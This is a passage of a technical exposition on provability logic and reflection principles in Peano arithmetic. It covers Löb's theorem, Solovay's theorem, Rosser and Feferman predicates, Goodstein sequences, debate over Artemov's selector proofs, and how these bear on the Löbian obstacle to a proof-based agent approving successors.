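There are two rules. From A and A → B, infer B. From a theorem A, infer □A.

The first axiom is D2, and the rule that adds a box is D1. The second axiom is Löb's theorem formalized in PA, which means PA proves that if □A → A has a proof, then A has a proof. To show this, let X be the sentence □(□A → A) → □A. By Löb's theorem, it is enough for PA to prove □X → X. Suppose □X and □(□A → A). D3 gives □□(□A → A), and with □X and D2 this gives □□A. D2 applied to □(□A → A) and □□A then gives □A.

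GL doesn't need D3 as an axiom, because D3 follows from the other axioms. Let B be "A and □A". If A and □B hold, then □A holds too, since B includes A. So A implies □B → B, and GL proves □A → □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom, □(□B → B) implies □B, which implies □□A because B also includes □A.

Logics of knowledge usually have □A → A as an axiom, because whatever someone knows is true. Adding this axiom to GL produces a contradiction. Taking A to be ⊥ gives □⊥ → ⊥. The box rule then gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom turns this into □⊥, and ⊥ follows from □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥.

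#### Finite trees

One can test whether GL proves a formula by looking for a tree with a world where the formula is false. A tree is a finite set of points, called worlds, that branch upwards from a root. Each letter is true or false at each world, and the connectives work as usual. The formula □A is true at a world exactly when A is true at every world above it, however far up. A world at the top has nothing above it, so every formula of the form □A is true there, even □⊥. In 1971 Krister Segerberg showed that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such tree.

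Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, is true at every world of a finite tree. Suppose □A is false at some world w. Then A is false at some world above w. Because the tree is finite, we can choose such a world v so that A is true at every world above v. Then □A is true at v but A is false there, so □A → A is false at v. Since v is above w, □(□A → A) is false at w, as the axiom requires.

One example is the formula □p ∨ □¬p (where ∨ means "or"), which in arithmetic means that PA either proves p or proves its negation. Let the tree have a root r and two worlds above it, a and b, and let p be true only at a.

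| World | p | □p | □¬p | □p ∨ □¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (top) | true | true | true | true |
| b (top) | false | true | true | true |
| r (root) | false | false, because p is false at b | false, because ¬p is false at a | false |

The formula is false at the root, so GL does not prove it. A smaller tree with just one world, where p is false, refutes □p → p, because □p is automatically true there.

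#### Solovay's theorem

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that these calculations give information about PA. A modal formula becomes a sentence of arithmetic when each letter is replaced by a sentence of arithmetic and □ by PA's provability predicate. GL proves the formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that can result from such a replacement. The forward direction follows from D1, D2 and the internal version of Löb's theorem. For the converse, Solovay took a tree on which the formula is false and imitated it with sentences of arithmetic to produce a sentence that results from such a replacement and that PA does not prove.

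Applied to the table, the theorem shows that there is a sentence σ such that PA does not prove □σ ∨ □¬σ. If PA proved σ or ¬σ, then by D1 it would also prove □σ or □¬σ, and therefore the disjunction. So PA proves neither σ nor ¬σ, and a tree with three worlds is enough to show that PA is incomplete.

A program can always decide whether GL proves a formula, because it only has to search trees up to a certain depth. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the formula's length, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within such a limit. No program can decide in general what PA proves. Arbital's *Provability logic* attributes the difference to GL dealing only with a restricted class of sentences. It adds that if GL does not prove a formula, some replacement of the formula's letters by arithmetical sentences gives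 a sentence PA cannot prove, but other replacements may still give theorems. For instance, GL does not prove □p → p, but PA proves it when p is 0 = 0.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that in GL, a self-referential equivalence such as p ↔ ¬□p has a solution that does not contain p, provided that p appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side. The solution is unique up to provable equivalence, and an algorithm can calculate it. For p ↔ ¬□p, the solution is ¬□⊥, so PA proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. Agents that cooperate by Löb's theorem depend on equivalences of this kind.

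Solovay's theorem also holds for many other theories that have a small amount of induction, can prove that 2ˣ exists for every number x, and never prove that some number passes a finite check when none does. An agent that moves from PA to a stronger sound theory therefore gains no new general principle about its own provability, since GL describes provability in both theories equally well.

### Other provability predicates

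The results above concern one way to express provability. An agent might be able to escape Löb's theorem by describing its proofs differently. Some formulas hold for exactly the sentences PA proves, yet PA can prove that they do not hold for 0 = S0.

Barkley Rosser introduced the best-known example in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. In his version, which can be written □ᴿφ, φ counts as provable if

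some number y codes a proof of φ, and no number smaller than y codes a proof of ¬φ.

If PA is consistent, no sentence has both a proof and a refutation, so the extra clause excludes nothing. □ᴿφ is then true exactly when □φ is.

PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ by a finite check. Some number q codes a PA proof of 0 ≠ S0. No number above q can satisfy Rosser's condition for 0 = S0, because q is smaller and codes a refutation. For each of the remaining numbers, those up to q, PA proves that it does not code a proof of 0 = S0. Even the very weak Robinson arithmetic can prove the corresponding sentence about itself, which is an exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023).

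The second incompleteness theorem still holds, so Rosser's predicate must fail one of the conditions behind it. It satisfies D1, since PA can check the finitely many numbers below a given proof. No Rosser predicate satisfies both D2 and D3, as *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) explains. Which one fails depends on how one codes the proofs. Logicians have constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy D2 and others that satisfy D3, according to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022).

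One would expect D2 to fail for an ordinary coding. Suppose φ → ψ and φ each have a proof and no refutation with a smaller code. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of ψ, but its code is larger than either of theirs, and a proof of ¬ψ might have a smaller code. This can't happen if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule this out in general.

Solomon Feferman found a different kind of example in 1960 by changing the description of the axioms. His description lists the axioms of PA in order and counts an axiom only if it is consistent together with all the earlier ones. □ᶠφ means "φ has a proof from axioms that count". If PA is consistent, every axiom counts. PA can prove separately for each axiom that it counts, because PA can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms.

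PA also proves ¬□ᶠ⊥, almost by definition. Any proof of a contradiction would use finitely many axioms, and the last of these in the list would count as an axiom only if the axioms up to and including it were consistent, so no such proof can exist. Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, so it must fail D3. Feferman also showed that the second incompleteness theorem holds whenever the formula for the axioms has the form "there is a number such that …", where a finite calculation can check the rest. His own formula lacks this form because it requires consistency, which means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction.

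Neither ¬□ᴿ⊥ nor ¬□ᶠ⊥ gives an agent grounds to trust PA, because each can be true even if PA is inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, ¬□ᴿ⊥ would still be true as long as the shortest refutation of 0 = S0 had a smaller code than its shortest proof. The sentence ¬□ᶠ⊥ would also be true, because □ᶠ would leave out the first axiom that is inconsistent with those before it, along with every later axiom, and so describe a smaller, consistent theory.

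The sentences also do not help the first agent reason about the helper, which writes a pair once its checker accepts an ordinary proof (□). To use ¬□ᴿ⊥, the first agent would have to prove that whatever has an ordinary proof also has a Rosser proof. This would include proving □⊥ → □ᴿ⊥, which together with ¬□ᴿ⊥ gives ¬□⊥, and PA cannot prove ¬□⊥. The same problem arises with □ᶠ. Both □ᴿ and □ᶠ agree with □ if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that they agree.

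A designer might instead build a helper that accepts only Rosser proofs. Before acting on a proof, the helper would have to check every smaller number for a refutation, which means checking about 2²⁴³⁰ numbers even for the one-line proof of 0 = 0. Suppose it could do this anyway. For any particular claim φ that PA refutes, such as 5 + 2 = 8, PA can prove □ᴿφ → φ by the same kind of finite check as before. But the first agent would have to refute each wrong pair itself, which is the work it built the helper to avoid.

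The Rosser version of the step also fails for some sentences. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R for which PA proves R ↔ ¬□ᴿR. If PA proved □ᴿR → R, then □ᴿR would imply its own negation, so PA would prove ¬□ᴿR and hence R. But Rosser showed that a consistent PA proves neither R nor ¬R, so it does not prove □ᴿR → R.

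## Reflection principles: adding the claim that what is proved is true

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. Changing the provability predicate does not help the agent. A designer who believes PA is sound can instead add reflection principles, which are axioms stating that what a given theory proves is true. The enlarged theory is sound if PA is, but what it proves depends on which sentences the designer adds.

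### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

Here are the three main principles in order of increasing strength:

- **Consistency:** ¬□⊥.
- **Local reflection:** □φ → φ, with one axiom for each sentence φ.
- **Uniform reflection:** ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), with one axiom for each formula φ(x). Here □φ(x) means that PA proves the sentence that results from putting the number x into φ.

Local reflection includes consistency as the case where φ is ⊥. Uniform reflection includes local reflection, because φ(x) need not mention x.

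Consistency alone guarantees that theorems of a certain form are true. Logicians call a sentence Σ₁ if it has the form "there is a number such that …" and Π₁ if it has the form "for every number, …", where a finite calculation can check the rest. PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence, since the number and the calculation together give a proof, and PA can prove this fact about itself. If PA proved a false Π₁ sentence, it would also prove the negation, which is a true Σ₁ sentence, and so would be inconsistent. PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥ can therefore prove that all Π₁ theorems of PA are true. Consistency is equivalent to reflection for Π₁ sentences, as Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs*.

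This is enough for the two registers. A calculation settles whether a pair has sum 8 and product 12. If a helper that uses PA proved that a wrong pair was correct, PA would be inconsistent, because it also proves that the pair is wrong. A first agent that uses PA plus the claim that PA is consistent can rule this out, so it can approve the helper. Its theory is then stronger than the helper's.

Local reflection does not follow from consistency. Its instance for the sentence □⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥. Together with ¬□⊥, this gives ¬□□⊥, meaning that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. PA proves its own inconsistency exactly when PA + ¬□⊥ is inconsistent. So if PA + ¬□⊥ proved the instance, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is sound.

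Local and uniform reflection look more alike, because both cover every formula. Local reflection has a separate axiom for each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, whereas uniform reflection covers them all in a single axiom. A theorem Reuben Goodstein published in 1944 shows how much this difference matters.

### Goodstein sequences

To start a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins as follows:

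| Base | Value | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

It does reach 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

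The ordinals in the last column show why every such sequence ends. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers is ω, and later ones include ω + 1, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the values must reach 0.

All these ordinals lie below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can code the ordinals below ε₀ as finite expressions and compare them. It needs transfinite induction to prove that descending sequences end. Transfinite induction up to an ordinal α is the principle that if φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then φ holds of every ordinal below α. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used induction up to ε₀ to prove the consistency of PA, so PA cannot prove this induction for all formulas.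 He also showed that PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀.

Each individual Goodstein sequence starts at some ordinal below ε₀, so PA can prove that it ends. A program can turn any starting number m into such a proof, and PA can verify that the program always works. PA therefore proves that, for every m, it can prove that the sequence starting at m ends. Gadsby lists this result among several of the same form.

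Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. One reason is that the number of steps from m to 0 grows faster than any function that PA can prove to be defined for every input. Goodstein came close to this result himself. According to Rathjen's *Goodstein revisited* (2014), Goodstein's paper was originally called "A note on Gentzen's theorem" and contained a passage on unprovability, which he removed before publication.

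### Why consistency is not enough

The 2013 draft left it unchecked whether uniform reflection would close this gap where consistency does not. Results in logic confirm that it does.

If some Goodstein sequence never ended, PA's proof that it ends would have a false conclusion. But PA might still be consistent, because no finite calculation could show that the sequence never ends. This suggests that consistency is the wrong kind of assumption, which can be proved using the growth rate.

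PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem even with the help of a true Π₁ sentence, such as the consistency of PA. Suppose it could, using the true sentence "ψ(y) for every y". Then PA alone would prove that for every m there is a y such that either the sequence from m has ended by step y or ψ(y) is false. PA would therefore prove that a program searching for the first such y always succeeds. Since ψ(y) is never false, the program would calculate the number of steps from m to 0, but that function grows too fast for PA to prove that such a search always succeeds.

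Local reflection fails for the same reason. Its axioms have the form □φ → φ. If PA proves φ, the axiom is a theorem of PA. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π₁ sentence and the axiom follows from it. A proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so everything local reflection proves follows from PA and finitely many true Π₁ sentences.

With uniform reflection the proof is very short. Let G(m) be "the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0".

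1. ∀m □G(m) (a theorem of PA)
2. ∀m (□G(m) → G(m)) (uniform reflection)
3. ∀m G(m) (lines 1 and 2)

Suppose a machine takes a number m, pays $20 if the Goodstein sequence from m ends, and charges $1000 if it doesn't. A helper enters a number only after proving in PA that its sequence ends. Another agent whose only extra axiom is that PA is consistent cannot prove that the helper is safe, but one with uniform reflection for PA can.

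Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed that adding uniform reflection to PA has the same effect as adding induction up to ε₀ for every formula. One direction uses the argument just given for Goodstein sequences. PA proves that, for each ordinal below ε₀, it can prove induction up to that ordinal, and uniform reflection then gives induction up to all of them at once. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) uses a similar argument for a restricted form of local reflection.

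The other direction starts from a proof in PA and unfolds it into an infinite tree. The tree may use the ω-rule, which infers ∀x φ(x) from the premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Gentzen's method removes detours through formulas more complex than the conclusion needs. Induction up to ε₀ then shows that every line of the tree is true, as *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) outlines.

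Goodstein's theorem needs only a small part of uniform reflection, since G(m) is a Σ₁ formula. Goodstein also considered more general sequences, in which the base may increase by more than 1 at a time. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states a theorem that PA proves two statements equivalent: that all such sequences end when a program of a certain simple kind (called primitive recursive) supplies the bases, and that PA proves no false Σ₁ sentence.

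### Proving the consistency of finite parts

PA can also prove every case of its own consistency without proving the general statement. The proof uses partial truth predicates.

No formula of PA defines truth for all sentences, since the diagonal lemma would then give a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood. But one formula does define truth for all Σ₁ sentences, because such a sentence is true if some number passes the finite check it describes. From this formula one can build another for sentences of the form "there is a number x such that for every number y …", and then continue through more alternations of "there is" and "for every". This gives a series of formulas Tr₁, Tr₂, Tr₃, …, each covering more sentences than the one before. For any sentence φ that Trₙ covers, PA proves that Trₙ holds of φ if and only if φ.

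Now take, say, the first hundred axioms of PA. Some Trₙ covers them all, and PA can prove that each is true in the sense of Trₙ. The usual argument for soundness, by induction on the number of lines, then shows that every line of a proof from these axioms is true, and PA can carry it out because Trₙ is a formula of its language. Since 0 = S0 is not true, no such proof ends with it. (A proof might pass through formulas too complex for Trₙ, but Gentzen's method can remove them first.)

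Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952 that PA can prove the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. So no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA, because otherwise PA would prove its own consistency.

For any n, a program can write out a PA proof that PAₙ, the first n axioms of PA, is consistent. PA can verify the program, so it proves ∀n □(PAₙ is consistent). It does not prove ∀n (PAₙ is consistent), which is equivalent to the consistency of PA because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms.

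### Does PA prove its own consistency after all?

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks that it does. He first argued for this in a preprint, *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. David Hilbert, whose programme called for consistency proofs, treated consistency as a series of claims, one for each finite derivation D: "D does not contain a contradiction".
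2. To prove a series of claims in a theory, it is enough to give a program that produces a proof of each claim, together with a proof in the theory that the program always works. Artemov calls the pair a selector proof.
3. PA has a selector proof of its own consistency. Given a derivation D, the program finds a Trₙ that covers every formula in D and writes a proof that all of them are true in that sense, so that 0 = S0 is not among them.
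4. The sentence ¬□⊥ is stronger than the series, because in a nonstandard model it also covers nonstandard numbers, which code no real derivation. Gödel's theorem shows only that PA cannot prove this stronger claim.

He supports the second step by pointing out that mathematicians already accept such proofs. To show in arithmetic that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they explain how to calculate its coefficients and prove the resulting equation for any given pair. PA has no single sentence about all polynomials of this kind, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic cannot prove the fact.

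When the preprint appeared, Timothy Chow (2019) replied on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics that logicians had long known how to prove in PA the consistency of arbitrarily large parts of PA. He saw no new philosophical insight in the result.

Richard Kimberly Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, made a more damaging objection. Let T be any theory containing Robinson arithmetic, and let n be any number. If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T, then T proves this by calculation. If n does code one, T is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including the false claim that n codes no such proof. Either way, T proves that n codes no proof of a contradiction. Even arithmetic with weak induction (IΣ₁) can prove this, including when T is PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. The formal result alone therefore cannot be evidence that a theory is consistent.

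Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had criticised a technical notion that Artemov himself had rejected. In later papers he describes a selector that works by Heck's trick and calls its proofs fake, because they would exist even if D did contain a contradiction. He requires a selector proof to formalise an ordinary mathematical argument that shows why D is free of contradictions. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) admits that this is an informal judgement, but fairly points out that defenders of the usual view also make one when they refuse to count Rosser's version of consistency.

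In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) keeps the same distinction and extends the construction to set theory. He places selector proofs between separate proofs of each instance and a proof of the single consistency sentence. He does not think selector proofs challenge Gödel's theorem.

A result of Gadsby's shows that the formal part contains little. If a calculation can check F(x) for each x, then PA proves "every F(x) has a proof in PA" exactly when it proves "if PA is consistent, then F(x) for every x". When F(x) is "x does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA", the second statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + ¬□⊥. Gadsby's result explains this, because PA cannot prove "if PA is consistent,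 then PA + ¬□⊥ is consistent".

Which of the two notions should be called "consistency" matters little to a proof-based agent. As Artemov says, selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. He also claims that they remove a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, which is reasonable for checking derivations one at a time. For any particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", because a calculation shows whether n codes such a proof, and if it does, PA proves φ. But the first agent at the registers has to approve its helper before the helper has found a proof, so it again needs □φ → φ, a single sentence that covers every n.

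### Adding reflection again and again

A theory that consists of PA and uniform reflection for PA still lacks reflection for itself. A designer can add that too, and then continue. Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939. The sequence starts with T₀ = PA, and each next theory Tₐ₊₁ is Tₐ plus reflection for Tₐ. After infinitely many steps, Tω collects everything in T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and the sequence continues with Tω₊₁. (Followed downwards, a finite part of it gives a chain of agents in which each can approve the next, weaker one.)

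Turing used local reflection, and showed that for every true Π₁ sentence φ there is a sequence that proves φ by stage ω + 1. This result does not give a method for settling Π₁ questions, which include many famous open problems. A simplified version that adds only consistency statements shows why.

Let φ be "ψ(n) for every n", where a calculation can check each ψ(n). Let S be the theory whose axioms are listed by the following program. The program starts with the axioms of PA, then adds the statement that PA is consistent, then the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. Before each stage n, it checks ψ(n). If a check fails, it adds the axiom "S is consistent", which it can write down because a program can refer to its own code.

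If φ were false, some check would fail and S would prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, S would then be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if S is consistent, φ is true. The theory at stage ω + 1 is S plus the statement that S is consistent, so it proves φ.

Since φ is true, no check fails, and S has the same axioms as it would without the checks. But nobody can know that no check fails without knowing that φ is true. The same recipe applied to a false sentence also gives a proof of it, but from an inconsistent theory. The information about φ was already in the program's description of the sequence, and the reflection steps only recovered it.

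Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection could prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but proved that repeated uniform reflection can, a result known as Feferman's completeness theorem. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that his proof imitates the ω-rule by repeating reflection along a carefully chosen ordinal notation.

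Feferman's original argument is notoriously hard. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give simpler proofs, one of which shows where the information comes from. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, they construct a program that puts certain numbers in an order L. A modest extension of PA that can also refer to sets of numbers proves that φ is true exactly when L is a well-order, meaning it has no infinite descending sequence. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one further step, proves transfinite induction along L, and φ follows.

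PA can verify that L is an order, but not in general that it is a well-order. The construction can also be carried out when φ is false, but then L has an infinite descending sequence and the theory at the end of the process proves a falsehood. To use the method safely, a reasoner must first find out that L is a well-order, which is as hard as finding out whether φ is true.

A sentence is Πₖ if it begins with k alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every". Feferman's proof needed sequences of length up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)), but Pakhomov and colleagues found that a much shorter sequence, of length ωⁿ + 1, is enough for any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence. Goodstein's theorem is Π₂, so the case n = 1 covers it, with length ω + 1. They also showed that the bound is sharp, because for each n some true Π₂ₙ sentence has no proof from any such sequence of length ωⁿ or less.

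Because these bounds are so low, the number of reflection steps needed to prove a truth does not in general measure how deep it is. The measure does work for natural ordinal notations, which have no sentence encoded in them.

A reasoner could also fix one path through the notations in advance and follow it. Feferman and others showed that some paths yield every truth of arithmetic, though Feferman stressed that these results have limited significance for what anyone can come to know. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that no such path has even a Σ¹₁ definition, a much weaker requirement than having a program that lists it. A reasoner with a program for the whole sequence has, in effect, one theory with a checkable list of axioms, and the first incompleteness theorem applies to that theory if it is consistent.

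### Does accepting PA commit one to reflection?

Most people who accept PA would also accept that its theorems are true. Philosophers disagree about whether they are obliged to. The case for an obligation, often called the implicit commitment thesis, goes like this:

1. To accept PA is to accept its axioms and be willing to rely on whatever follows from them.
2. Someone who accepts PA can therefore see that, for each number n, they should accept φ(n) if PA proves it.
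3. Someone who sees this for each number should accept the general statement: for every x, if PA proves φ(x), then φ(x).
4. So accepting PA commits one to uniform reflection for PA.

Feferman motivated reflection principles as statements that make explicit what a person already assumes in trusting a set of axioms. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, begins with a weaker form of this idea. If we accept a theory of sets, we would expect to accept that it is consistent too, so a theory of everything we believe about sets should be able to prove its own consistency.

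Walter Dean's *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015) challenges the first premise, because a person's reasons for accepting a theory can fail to support anything beyond it. His main examples include finitists, who accept only reasoning about finite objects. On one well-known account, their mathematics is exactly primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA. But PRA plus uniform reflection for PRA proves all the axioms of PA, including induction for formulas that finitists do not consider meaningful. If the thesis were correct, nobody could coherently accept PRA without accepting anything stronger. Dean counts this against the thesis, although a critic of finitism could count it against finitism.

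The move from the second premise to the third is the one PA cannot make for Goodstein sequences. Cezary Cieśliński's *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth* (2017) makes this move an explicit rule about belief. A reasoner who has shown that every φ(n) is believable may conclude that ∀x φ(x) is believable. PA proves that, for all numbers n and m, PA can prove "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". The rule turns these separate statements into a single general one, which is uniform reflection.

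Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai reach the same conclusion from two conditions on commitment. Roughly, the first is that two sets of axioms carry the same commitments if there is a simple way to verify that they are equivalent, and the second is that someone whose axioms verifiably include every φ(n) is committed to ∀x φ(x). *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) develops this framework and shows that the commitments it describes include at least uniform reflection. The derivations are valid, but Dean's finitist need not accept their conclusion, because he has no reason to accept a rule for inferring the general statement from all its instances when φ is a formula he does not recognise as a finitist.

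Leon Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) holds that reflecting on a theory can give a person warranted belief in its reflection principles without justifying them, so the process need not supply an argument for them. On this view, someone who accepts PA may go on to accept its consistency even without a non-circular proof. This describes mathematicians well, since few of them came to trust PA through induction up to ε₀.

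None of these accounts lets a proof-based agent prove anything new. An agent that acts only on proofs in PA will not act on uniform reflection until a designer adds the principle to its axioms, even if accepting PA commits the agent to it. The designer then has the same reasons to add a reflection principle for the enlarged theory, which does not have one for itself.

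## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor with the same axioms

The first agent at the registers wants to build a helper that uses the same theory T. It must first prove in T that the helper will leave the registers either correct or untouched. In general it can't, and the 2013 draft calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

### The argument in steps

Let C(m, n) be the claim that m + n = 8 and m · n = 12, and assume that T is consistent.

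1. The first agent builds the helper only if T proves that the registers will then end up correct or untouched.
2. The helper writes m and n only after it finds a proof of C(m, n).
3. The first agent cannot foresee which pair the helper will write or which proof it will find (the Vingean principle).
4. The first agent judges the building of a helper by the same rule as any other action (the naturalistic principle).
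5. The helper's proofs are in T, the first agent's own theory (the tiling principle).
6. The first agent therefore has to argue from the helper's design, and for this T must prove □C(m, n) → C(m, n) for every pair the helper might write.
7. By Löb's theorem, T proves □C(m, n) → C(m, n) only if it proves C(m, n).
8. T refutes C(1, 1), so it does not prove □C(1, 1) → C(1, 1). The first agent cannot exclude the possibility that the helper will write 1 and 1, so it does not build the helper.

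For a general goal G, the successor takes an action b only if T proves b → G. To approve the successor, the first agent must prove □(b → G) → (b → G) in T for every action b available to the successor, but T proves this only for actions where it already proves b → G.

The Vingean principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who found that he could not write convincingly about minds far more intelligent than his own. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had good reason to expect it to win, but they could not predict its moves. Anyone who could always predict its moves could have played equally well.

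The naturalistic principle treats the agent, the helper and the registers as parts of one world. Building a helper changes that world, just as writing a number does, so the agent should not need a separate kind of reasoning for it. MIRI gave a similar reason for its interest in Löb's theorem when it released an introduction to the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire in 2015. It said the theorem illustrates what happens when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

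Even an agent that never builds a successor can face the same obstacle. Suppose it has to decide whether to stay switched on for another minute. If it stays on, its later self, which also uses T, will write whatever pair it proves correct. To justify staying on, the agent needs the same general step from "there is a proof" to "it is true".

### When another proof exists

The argument rules out a proof from the helper's design, but T may contain another proof that the helper writes a correct pair. Suppose the helper goes through all proofs in T in order, with no time limit. For sum 8 and product 12, T has a proof that traces each step of the search and shows that the helper writes a correct pair, but once the first agent has traced the search, it no longer needs a helper.

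If the required product is 17 instead of 12, no pair is correct, because two whole numbers with sum 8 have a product of at most 16. The helper should then search forever without writing anything. It will write a pair only if T proves a false equation. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every equation, and the helper would eventually find such a proof. The claim that this helper is safe is therefore equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove either claim.

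Both cases matter if the machine announces the sum and product only after the first agent has built the helper. The first agent must then cover every possible announcement in advance, including a sum of 8 and a product of 17, so it cannot approve the helper. Limiting the helper's search time helps in principle, because the helper can then reach only finitely many proofs. T can confirm that none of them proves a false equation, but the direct way is to check them all, which takes at least as long as the helper's own search.

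Many safe programs have no proof of safety, so an agent that builds only programs it can prove safe has to reject some safe designs. A cautious agent could accept that familiar limit on verification, but here the designs it has to reject include its own.

### Successors that grow weaker

An agent can approve a helper that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be a sequence like Turing's, but with uniform reflection at each step and the axioms about the machine included in T₀.

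An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can still write numbers into registers, but it cannot approve another general-purpose agent, even one just like itself.

Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than the agent that built it. For example, T₁ proves that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, which T₀ cannot prove. Suppose flipping a switch earns $20 if they all do and loses $1000 otherwise. The agent with T₁ would flip it, but its successor with T₀ would not. A series of agents meant to improve itself could therefore justify fewer actions in each generation.

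A longer hierarchy allows longer chains of successors, but every chain still ends. Tω includes every Tₙ, so an agent that uses Tω can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any number n. It has to choose a specific n, though, and if it chooses a million, the chain can continue for only a million more steps after that successor. An agent that uses Tω₊₁ can build a successor that uses Tω and let that successor choose n, but the choice again limits the number of remaining steps. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of agents that moves down this hierarchy is finite too.

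A designer could start with an n so large that no physical machine would ever use it up. This might be good enough for engineering, but it doesn't explain why each generation of agents should trust a little less than the one before, when a rewrite leaves their methods of proof just as reliable.

### Requirements for a solution

The draft names four properties that a satisfactory design should have:

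- **Indefinitely tiling trust:** an agent can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, with no limit on the number of generations.
- **Reflectively coherent quantified belief:** an agent that believes it would believe φ(n) for each number n also believes that φ(n) holds for every n.
- **Reflective trust:** an agent expects the conclusions of its own reasoning to be true, including those it has yet to reach.
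- **Naturalistic trust:** an agent can extend this trust to other reasoners in its environment, and it does so through the same reasoning it applies to everything else.

If belief means proof in T, no consistent theory T that contains PA has the second property. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". By the argument Heck used against Artemov, T proves that it can prove φ(n) for every n. If T also proved that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Goodstein sequences give a less artificial example for PA.

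Quick repairs tend to fail one of these requirements or lead to a contradiction. For example, giving an agent reflective trust directly, through a theory S that consists of T and axioms stating that whatever S proves is true, leads to a contradiction. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such axioms, but S then proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means "S proves", so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ.

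Starting at Tω avoids the contradiction because Tω has reflection for each Tₙ but not for itself. For the same reason, starting there does not support trust through an endless chain of successors.

A third idea, letting theories grow stronger with each generation, also fails. An agent with T would build a successor with T plus reflection for T, which would build a still stronger one. The first agent can't approve its successor because the stronger theory includes T, so if T proved that theory consistent, it would also prove T consistent.

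### Objections to the argument

#### Why insist on proofs?

Löb's theorem does not require an agent to demand a proof before it acts. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents tile. The other objections are to different parts of the argument and leave the proof requirement in place.

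#### Looking at the proof first

Suppose the helper sends its proof to the first agent instead of writing to the registers. The first agent runs its checker on the proof, obtains C(2, 6) as a theorem of its own, and writes the pair. It needs no reflection principle, because it never has to judge a proof it hasn't seen. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the helper can still save it a lot of work.

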